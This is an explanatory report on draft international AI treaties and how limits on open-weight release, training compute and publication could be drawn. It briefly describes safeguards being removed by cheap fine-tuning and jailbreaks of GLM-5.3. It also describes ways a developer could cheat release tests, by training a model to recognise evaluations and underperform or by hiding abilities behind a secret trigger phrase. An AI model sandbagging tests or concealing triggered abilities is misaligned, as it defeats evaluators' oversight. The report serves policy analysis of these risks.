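# International AI agreements that would restrict open-weight release and publication

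## What would such an agreement restrict, and why?

Several researchers and organisations have proposed international agreements that would govern how artificial intelligence spreads, as well as how companies build it. Under these proposals, governments would forbid their companies to put certain trained models online for anyone to download. Some proposals would also limit what researchers may publish about training methods and have governments monitor the people who know those methods. No agreement of this kind is in force. The most complete text is a draft treaty that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025 (the "MIRI draft").

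Diplomats have made less progress. AI governance researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that Washington and Beijing had agreed to further talks on AI after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. American media had listed the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the summit's topics, though without official confirmation.

### What a developer releases

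A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers start with random weights, run text through the model, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next word slightly better, repeating this across trillions of words. To run the trained model, a computer combines the user's text with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions to produce a reply. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model without further help from its developer.

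Training a model is expensive, but the resulting file of weights can be copied at little cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) to train a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, released in July 2025. At two bytes per parameter, the finished file is 470 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

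A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. It can offer API access, keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests that customers send through an application programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, which is called open release, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and code private, so the model is not necessarily open-source in the full sense. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws this distinction.

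Developers keep control of a model when they offer it only through an API. They can watch for misuse, run classifiers (small programs that flag dangerous requests), ban users, fix flawed safeguards, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these controls but also describes the benefits of open weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. Nobody else can change or discontinue the model a business relies on, and some kinds of safety research need the weights themselves. Open models are also often cheaper. At list prices, one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that got about as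 far.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Once a model's weights are released, people copy them, share them and run them on private machines that no one monitors. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch". A government can order a website to remove the weights, which will slow new downloads, but existing copies will keep working.

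Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove this training. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen material, with as few as ten hostile examples and at a cost of under 20 cents. He thinks this suggests that restricting downloads is misdirected, because Qi and colleagues also broke GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. This is a fair point about closed models but a weaker argument against limits on release. OpenAI could change or shut down its service as soon as it learned of the attack, whereas Meta, whose open model Llama-2 fell to the same method, could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

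Safeguards on newer open models have not held up much better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. They reported that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, but Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so that claim needs an outside check. The GLM-5.3 result fits what AISI found with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times.

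A treaty that restricts release has to prevent every upload, because a single upload by one company in one country supplies everyone, including states that never signed. By contrast, restrictions on training can stop the next training run even if they are adopted late.

(A release being final does not make it dangerous forever. People patch software, and an old model loses some of its value to attackers as they do. AISI accordingly treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as preparation time for defenders.)

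### The routes by which capability spreads

Researchers call the spread of AI capability from its first builders to others diffusion. A treaty could act directly on weights, on published methods and on people, since in each case somebody takes a decision that a government can see and can forbid or license:

- Weights: on November 4, 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from that day anyone with the hardware could run it.
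- Published methods: in 2017 researchers at Google described a network design called the transformer in a paper, and other companies went on to build their own language models on it.
- People: an engineer who has run large training jobs at one company can take a post abroad and rebuild from memory what her old employer never published.

Distillation and theft are harder for an agreement to prevent. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's outputs, for instance by sending millions of questions to a rival's API and training on the answers. Theft means copying weights the owner meant to keep private, for instance by breaking into the company's servers. People who do either try to hide it, and theft is already a crime, so another prohibition would add little. A treaty could more usefully place duties on the owner, such as meeting security standards for its servers, checking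 customers' identities and limiting bulk queries.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also blurs the line between closed and open models. Many observers believe Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress by distilling American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though several of those laboratories deny it. If the observers are right, developers can use a closed model that anyone can query to help build the next open one, and a limit on open release alone would not prevent this.

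### Two aims that call for different limits

People want these limits for two quite different reasons, and the difference starts to matter as soon as someone has to write the rule.

One aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, on the view that nobody yet knows how to control it. The MIRI draft has this aim. Open release of a strong model undermines it because anyone who downloads the model can train it further without paying for the first and largest round of training. Publishing better methods undermines it too, because they reach the same capability with less computation. This algorithmic progress makes a fixed legal limit on computation less protective over time.

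The other aim is to keep dangerous cyber or biological capability away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Loke and Casper base their argument on this concern in The Wire China. In a report of October 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Aiden Ament and colleagues demonstrated the cyber risk by using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and it turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

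If the aim is to prevent misuse, a company that trains a vastly more capable model and never lets the weights leave its servers could be acting responsibly, provided that the servers are secure and the company screens its users. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, training that model is the disaster the treaty exists to prevent. A treaty with that aim could still allow the release of a small open model that is mediocre at most things but gives good advice on growing a pathogen, because the model brings nobody noticeably closer to superintelligence. A treaty against misuse would have to restrict it.

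An agreement against superintelligence has to limit training first, including in closed laboratories. Its limits on release, publication and people keep others from getting around the limit on training. An agreement against misuse can leave most training unrestricted. It needs a threshold for what a model can do in tests of particular dangerous skills, applied at release. Its limits on publication can be narrow, covering the details of an unpatched software flaw, for example, but not a better way of training language models in general. It may not need a ban at all. Hedlin wants the United States to develop ways of removing dangerous cyber and biological abilities from open models before release, and suggests that it share them with China.

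The two aims also differ in how much they gain from delay. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it judged able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, to a limited group of trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3, which the same researchers consider strong at this kind of work, was available to everyone. Someone worried about misuse would value those five months, but they do little to address worries about superintelligence unless governments use them to reach a lasting agreement.

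### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The time that a limit on open release protects depends on how far open-weight models currently lag behind the leading model. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

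That test sets a low bar for open models, since one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled comparisons. If an open model must score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI gives two more reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

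AISI measured only cyber ability, and reported in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and taking programs apart. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. The seven-month figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, mainly a corporate network of about 20 machines. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gaps AISI measured in 2025 were mostly six to ten months, so open models had gained ground. But AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

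Later cyber results suggest that they had not repeated it by the summer. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. According to The Decoder, CAISI reported a score of 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's index rather than the British tasks, so comparing the two estimates does not show that the gap has widened.

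The newest general estimate of the lag between open and closed models is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared release dates as of December 3, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, and its weights came out 64 days after Anthropic released Fable. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the following 29 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only closed models that the public can use, so they too may understate the lag.

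Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models to lag by as much as nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American labs have made their models harder to distill. Raschka's count doesn't show this yet, but it would be early to see it, since Moonshot probably did much of the work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before these measures took hold.

A limit on open release would protect closed models' lead over open ones, which is about two to six months on general measures of capability and perhaps four to seven months on cyber tasks. It would first affect Chinese companies, which publish most of the strongest open models, and then everyone who downloads those models.

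Limits on open release invite the charge of technological exclusion, the complaint that a regime denies a technology to states that don't already have it. The charge arises because, as Gomes argues, countries without the chips to train their own models depend on weights that others have published.

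## Which draft agreements contain these limits, and what do they say?

Researchers have drafted at least three such agreements in full. All three would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and two would also ban publishing some AI research. None has an article on publishing a model's weights.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the simplest of the three drafts. It would cap training and includes a promise to negotiate an enforcement agency later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book treaty") accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty adds controls on AI chips, research and researchers, under a new international agency.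 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the "MIRI draft"; Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of those controls and much of the wording, but gives the deciding votes to the United States and China.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap like the one in the MIRI draft and examines how long it should last and how states should be able to leave the agreement. Finke did not draft a treaty.

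| | Miotti (2023) | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025) | Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft, 2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of models above the cap; human-level AI at any size | Training, AI chips, and some research and its publication | The same, with a narrower definition of restricted research | Training only |
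| At what line | 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards compulsory above 10²¹ | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for further training of existing ones; advance reports from 10²² | The same figures; on-site approval above 10²² | Assumes a cap like the MIRI draft's |
| Who decides | A yearly conference of member states, later an agency | A 15-member council, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | Member states, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
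| How long it lasts | Until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely | No end date | No end date | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| How a state leaves | Under a withdrawal clause in Article XIII | 12 months' notice, and surrender of large chip clusters | The same | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

### Who would run the MIRI draft's halt

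Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Article II of their draft defines superintelligence unusually narrowly, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test a model for that before training it, so if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the other parties are to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to prove only how much computation the developer used, not what it intended.

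An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, holds the political power. It sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites, and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The council can act only when all its members agree, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries that join can take part in the council's debates if invited, but cannot vote.

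Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement would work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave the final membership to negotiation and expect that other powerful states may get seats.

Before anyone in a member state trains a model with more than 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computation in about a week. A Brazilian university planning a run ten times as large would need permission from Washington and Beijing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The book treaty is less strict on this point. Its agency has 30 days to respond to a planned run, and the run is approved if the agency neither responds nor gives notice that it needs longer.

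Because the council needs consensus, either of its two members can also block action against itself. China could block a challenge inspection on Chinese soil, and the United States could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. In the book treaty, by contrast, eight of the fifteen council members could approve an inspection over the objections of the country concerned. The MIRI draft relies on intelligence agencies to make up for these vetoes. Under Article X, the two countries each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. China might then know that an American company was cheating and still be unable to get the council to declare a violation.

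### The power to change the rules

The technical body has divisions for tracking chips, checking what people use them for, classifying research and testing models. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, unless the council recalls them sooner. Normally the Director-General proposes changes to the technical rules, and the council's members can veto them.

When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can use an emergency power to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research (research that the agreement either prohibits or allows only under monitoring). For example, if a group found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, the Director-General could lower the main threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP that same day and prohibit further work on the method.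 The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it then by blocking approval.

It is less clear whether either government could end an emergency action sooner. Article III gives every council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. If that veto applies from the first day, the Director-General can act in an emergency only as long as neither government vetoes the action.

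The council can also amend the treaty if all its members agree. Other parties may recommend changes, which the council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. The United States and China could therefore add a ban on open release that bound every other party without giving them a vote. Under the book treaty, a single state can defeat an amendment by rejecting it, so one country with a large open-weight industry could permanently block such a ban.

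Under Miotti's 2023 draft, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects them to lower as training methods improve. This would be hard to sustain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, member states would have to lower the cap a hundredfold in a little over four years, to 10²² FLOP, to keep the same limit on capability. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in a week. The two 2025 texts restrict research and its publication largely to avoid having to keep lowering a cap in this way.

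### When the halt would end

The MIRI draft is of unlimited duration, and its articles contain no test for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions only in the report that accompanies the treaty text:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving such problems over several years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
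- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

They say the details are open to debate and that world leaders may also want answers to mass unemployment, concentrated power or geopolitical instability before the halt ends. They give no numbers or dates for any of these conditions. In practice, the halt would last until the United States and China both agreed to end it, so either could prolong it.

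The condition about proliferation means that governments would need strong controls on the spread of AI before large training runs resumed, and presumably afterwards too, when there would be far more capable models to release. But this draft's articles would limit the release of those models mainly by preventing anyone from training them. That protection would end with the halt, so the agreement would then need a new rule on release.

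Miotti's draft treaty lets the planned agency lift the cap if it acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But the same agency would carry out the research on how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own results.

Neither approach has much precedent. Finke looked at eight treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most only set out how a single state could leave.

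Finke then graded several kinds of condition by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, which is close to what Scher and colleagues have in mind, did best at tracking the danger. It got only a medium grade for verifiability and a low one for precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but the calendar is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. The global AI project did badly on states' freedom. Finke also warns that if the project had to include a particular country, that country would have considerable influence over how long the halt lasted. (These grades are one author's judgement, though the reasons for them are mostly easy to follow.)

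Finke's own recommendation is that the cap run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire.

This is attractive because governments could sign before agreeing on what "safe" means. The problem is that if they never agree, Finke's cap would end, whereas the MIRI draft's halt would stay in place. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume large-scale training could therefore withhold agreement for five years. Companies could also prepare for the cap to end. Finke acknowledges, in discussing fixed time limits generally, that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to get ready for a bigger push.

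An accidental lapse would undermine a limit on release more than a cap on training, because any weights published during the lapse would stay public.

### How a state would leave

Both 2025 treaty texts use a withdrawal clause taken from arms control treaties. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country, and it must give 12 months' notice.

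During those 12 months, both texts require the departing state to give up or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it has left, the remaining parties may sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They have North Korea in mind, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

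It is hard to see how this would work for the two countries that matter most. The MIRI draft requires a departing state's chips to go to "Executive Council-approved control", and the council decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would stay on the council for 12 more months and, on a literal reading of the draft, could veto every proposal for where its chips should go.

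Finke would let a state leave four months after giving notice. Finke chose this period for a case where a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

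These rules all cover chips and training runs. A state that withdrew from the MIRI draft agreement might lose its data centres, but it would keep its model weights and its researchers' knowledge, and it could publish both as soon as it left. The council might try to count weights among the "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that a departing state must surrender, but inspectors could not confirm that the state had handed over every copy.

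### Where open release comes in

Both 2025 treaty texts limit open release only by limiting training. If nobody may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, there will be no new ones to upload. The texts explicitly restrict publication only for research. Parties may not publish or teach what the agreement prohibits, and researchers who have worked on restricted topics may have to give interviews about their work. MIRI's *Summary*, which goes through the draft's fifteen articles one at a time, doesn't mention open release either.

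This leaves at least two gaps, and the larger one concerns models that already exist. An American company that had trained a powerful closed model before the agreement took effect could not train a bigger one, but no article appears to stop it from publishing the existing model's weights. Anyone who downloaded them could then train the model further, with up to 10²² FLOP, without telling anybody. Article I's ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" does not appear to cover publication, because it applies to such activities only "as described in this Agreement", and the later articles describe training, chips and research.

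The other gap concerns models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers may still train with approval. Some of these may turn out more capable than anyone expected. The technical body can pause a training run in progress and test the finished model. Under Article XIII, the tests are meant to show whether the thresholds need to change. The Director-General could respond to an alarming result by lowering the threshold for future models, but has no stated power to stop the developer from publishing the tested model's weights online. An inspector could perhaps refuse to approve a run unless the developer promised to keep the weights private, though the draft lists no such condition.

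Miotti's older and much shorter draft is stricter. It bans the "transfer, possession and use" of models above the cap as well as their development. Uploading weights is surely a transfer, and everyone who downloads them possesses the model. So the draft would forbid open release of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, old or new, without using the term.

Miotti's draft would also outlaw models that people already have on their machines. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The large version of Qwen3 is well above that threshold, so a hospital running its own copy would be in breach. Miotti doesn't explain how a state would find such copies. The draft requires states to rehearse stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but its example is withdrawing API access, which works only while no one but the owner has a copy.

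Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the training limits that it is not feasible to prevent people from using models whose weights are already public. They would instead ban only large modifications, which is why further training of older models has its own, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

The MIRI draft mentions open weights in its appendices. Appendix B lists steps that governments could take immediately. One is for the United States to work with China on standards for open model weights and for evaluations, in relation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another is for an American agency to assess how open-source models affect national security. The proposed standards address misuse, which is not the draft's main concern, and they get a single line. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether a standard would require testing a model before release, removing dangerous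 knowledge from it, or keeping some models private.

Appendix C sketches a hypothetical path in six stages, from today's situation to the full agreement and beyond. It begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Limits on training and research are negotiated in the third stage and take effect in the fourth. No stage mentions open release. The closest provision is in the second stage, when the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. If publishing weights counted as a deployment, each government would learn of the other country's large open releases in advance but would have no right to stop them.

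## How would a limit on open release be drawn?

None of the draft treaties sets a line for publishing weights, so negotiators would have to draw one. They could base it on how much computation a developer used to train the model, or on what the model can do in tests. They could also compare the model with those that anyone can already download, or make its developer wait a fixed time after a closed model of equal ability comes out before publishing the weights.

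The drafts use computation because they limit training, which happens before there is a finished model to test. A rule on release applies to a finished model, so it can rely on tests. Computation would still be useful for deciding which models need testing.

### Training computation

Developers can estimate computation before they start training. A common approximation counts six operations for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text and each parameter that the model uses to process it. If a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the run takes about

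6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The MIRI draft sets thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs, 10²³ for post-training (further training of an existing model) and 10²² for approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues put the main limit slightly below the computation used to train strong models of August 2025. They expect models under that limit to be safe if developers use the methods of that time, and they want some margin in case methods improve. They call their figures best guesses that need further study.

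The developer makes the first measurement. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, its government must report the planned computation to the agreement's technical body, along with all the training code and data. On-site inspectors check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model.

A developer might underestimate the computation it used by forgetting to count trial runs. It might also try to cheat by using less precise arithmetic and claiming that each operation should count for less, so the draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

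Splitting training into successive runs looks like a more promising way to cheat. Articles II and IV apply the limits to each training run and give no rule for adding runs together. On a literal reading, a developer could train one model in many runs of just under 10²² FLOP and report none of them. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, need about a week for each run, so reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years. Negotiators could close this gap by applying the limits to the total compute used to train a model across all runs.

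Distillation would be harder to deal with. When a large model generates the answers that a smaller one trains on, generating them changes no parameters, so it does not count as training under the draft's definition. The smaller model can end up much more capable than one would expect from its own FLOP count.

### Models that are already public

Scher and colleagues would still let people use public weights, but not retrain them heavily, because retraining needs hardware that is easier to monitor. People can run many models on machines they own, and a government would have to search those machines to stop them. Retraining a large model substantially takes many specialised chips, and the draft already requires states to find and monitor every cluster larger than sixteen H100s.

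Article II counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so it is subject to the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Without that cap, a developer could take a public model already trained with several times 10²⁴ FLOP and add almost as much training as the draft allows for a new model.

The lower limit might prevent models like DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by further training its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ in total. These estimates are rough, but if they are right, the extra training took 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit.

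Small changes would remain unrestricted, including the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Even fine-tuning the 40-billion-parameter model above on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the amount that triggers monitoring.

This matters little to a treaty against superintelligence, because removing a model's refusals brings it no closer to superintelligence. It is a serious gap in a treaty against misuse, and a limit on computation could close it only by covering almost everyone who adapts a model. Such a treaty would have to stop anyone from uploading the dangerous model.

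### Tested capability

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. A release rule could set such a limit, since testers can try the finished model on the tasks that worry them.

A developer might have to submit its weights to an institute such as AISI or CAISI a month or two before the planned release. Testers would first strip out the safety training, as anyone could after downloading the model. They would then measure how well the model could, for example, find software flaws or advise on growing a pathogen. If it scored above an agreed level, the developer would have to keep the weights private, or remove the dangerous ability and submit the model again.

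In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for reviewing AI models, but it is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* (2026).

Testers acting in good faith are most likely to err by underestimating a model. Success proves that a model can do a task, but it may fail only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time. When Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, each working attack cost roughly $1,000. A tester with a budget of $50 per attempt might have concluded that the model couldn't do it. People who download a model also have years to find better ways of using it, so the agreed level would need a safety margin.

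A developer could cheat by training the model to recognise the tests and do badly on them, or by hiding an ability behind a secret phrase. It could also submit a weaker model than the one it planned to publish. Testers can easily catch this substitution by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file they received with that of the file online. The other two methods are much harder to detect, though testers who can retrain the model have a better chance of bringing out a hidden ability.

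No institute could test every public model. By 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million, Gomes reports, many of them adapted from other people's. A threshold based on training compute would reduce the number to test. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and institutes could plausibly test that many. The threshold would need to be much lower for models trained on biological data, since a small specialised model might be dangerous too.

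### Two models under three rules

DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B show how much the choice of limit matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively.

Under the MIRI draft, neither company could have trained its model. V3 is at three times the limit and gpt-oss-120B is at five times. The draft allows exceptions for activities the technical body considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, but V3 and gpt-oss-120B are general-purpose language models.

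The European Union's AI Act is much more permissive. Gomes explains that under Article 51, regulators presume a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties but may try to rebut the presumption. V3 used about a third of that amount and gpt-oss-120B about half, so the presumption covers neither. Both are above 10²³ FLOP, which the European Commission's guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have some lighter duties.

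Under a capability test, whether a model could be released would depend on where negotiators set the threshold. If they barred the release of any model at least as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, V3 and gpt-oss-120B would probably both be allowed, because each came out at least ten months before GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model at the time.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120B |
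|---|---|---|
| Training computation | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MIRI draft (10²⁴) | Training banned | Training banned |
| EU AI Act (10²⁵) | No presumption of systemic risk | No presumption of systemic risk |
| Cyber test set at GLM-5.2's level | Release probably allowed | Release probably allowed |

A stricter test could separate the two models. If negotiators barred any model that gives a beginner useful help with growing a pathogen, testers would have to try both models, and they could not predict the results from the FLOP counts. If only one developer had removed virology papers from its training text, the model trained with less computation could easily be the more dangerous one.

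The verdicts also have different consequences. The MIRI limit would have prevented both models from being built, even as closed models. The European presumption adds duties but does not forbid publication. A failed capability test would stop the company from uploading the weights, but it could still sell access through its API.

DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B are already public, so under the MIRI draft anyone could in practice keep using them and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. That is about 3% of the computation used to train V3 and 2% of that used for gpt-oss-120B.

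Gomes argues that the European rules are weakest on modifications such as removing a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Removing the safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant.

### Comparison with models already public

Negotiators could instead allow the release of any model that is no more dangerous than the best one already available for download. This rule follows from the concession about existing weights. If a criminal can already download a model that writes working attacks, another model with the same ability gives him little he didn't have.

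Someone would have to keep an official list of the strongest open models and test each new model against those on it shortly before release. The tests would have to compare each dangerous skill separately, because a model could be mediocre overall and still be the best available at designing toxins.

In December 2026, such a rule would have affected companies very differently. Amazon's Ergo was well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Amazon could have published better models until it caught up, while Moonshot could not have published anything better than it already had.

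If every developer obeyed, open models would stay at their present level indefinitely. But a single release by a company outside the agreement could raise the permitted level for everyone, and nobody could lower it afterward. A developer that wanted to publish a stronger model would therefore benefit if someone else exceeded that level first. It might even pass its methods to a partner in a country that had not joined.

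Measurement error could also raise the level without anybody cheating. Test scores vary from run to run, so a fair rule would have to allow a model that scored slightly higher than the best open one. Suppose the tolerance were 2 points on Epoch AI's index. Each permitted release would become the new standard, so four releases in a row could raise the level by 8 points, which is the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models in early 2026. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the standard on the day of signature and changing it only by deliberate decision.

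### A fixed delay after a closed model

A delay would let open models keep improving but give defenders time to prepare. For example, a rule could bar developers from publishing a model's weights until a closed model of equal ability had been available for six months. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Under this rule, it would have had to wait until March 1, 2027.

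An official body would have to decide which closed model each open model matched and when the waiting period began. For GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, the release date allowed would have depended on the test. On AISI's simulated network attack it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the six-month waiting period would have ended in May. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so on that comparison Zhipu would have had to wait until August.

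A developer could try to shorten the wait by making its open model look weaker than it is, so that testers match it to an older closed model. A closed company could also delay its open competitors. If the waiting period began only when a closed model became available to the public, the company could offer its best model only to selected customers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, though for safety reasons. Starting the waiting period when a model is first used outside the company would prevent such delays, but it would give the wider public less time to prepare.

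The rule also fails if an open model outperforms every closed model. National Law Review reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If regulators had used that leaderboard, they would have had no closed model from which to count the delay. They could have started the delay when testers first saw Kimi K3, which would have made it a simple waiting period before publication.

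A delay would help less against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, since six months is a short time to develop a vaccine or stockpile protective equipment.

### What export controls can reach

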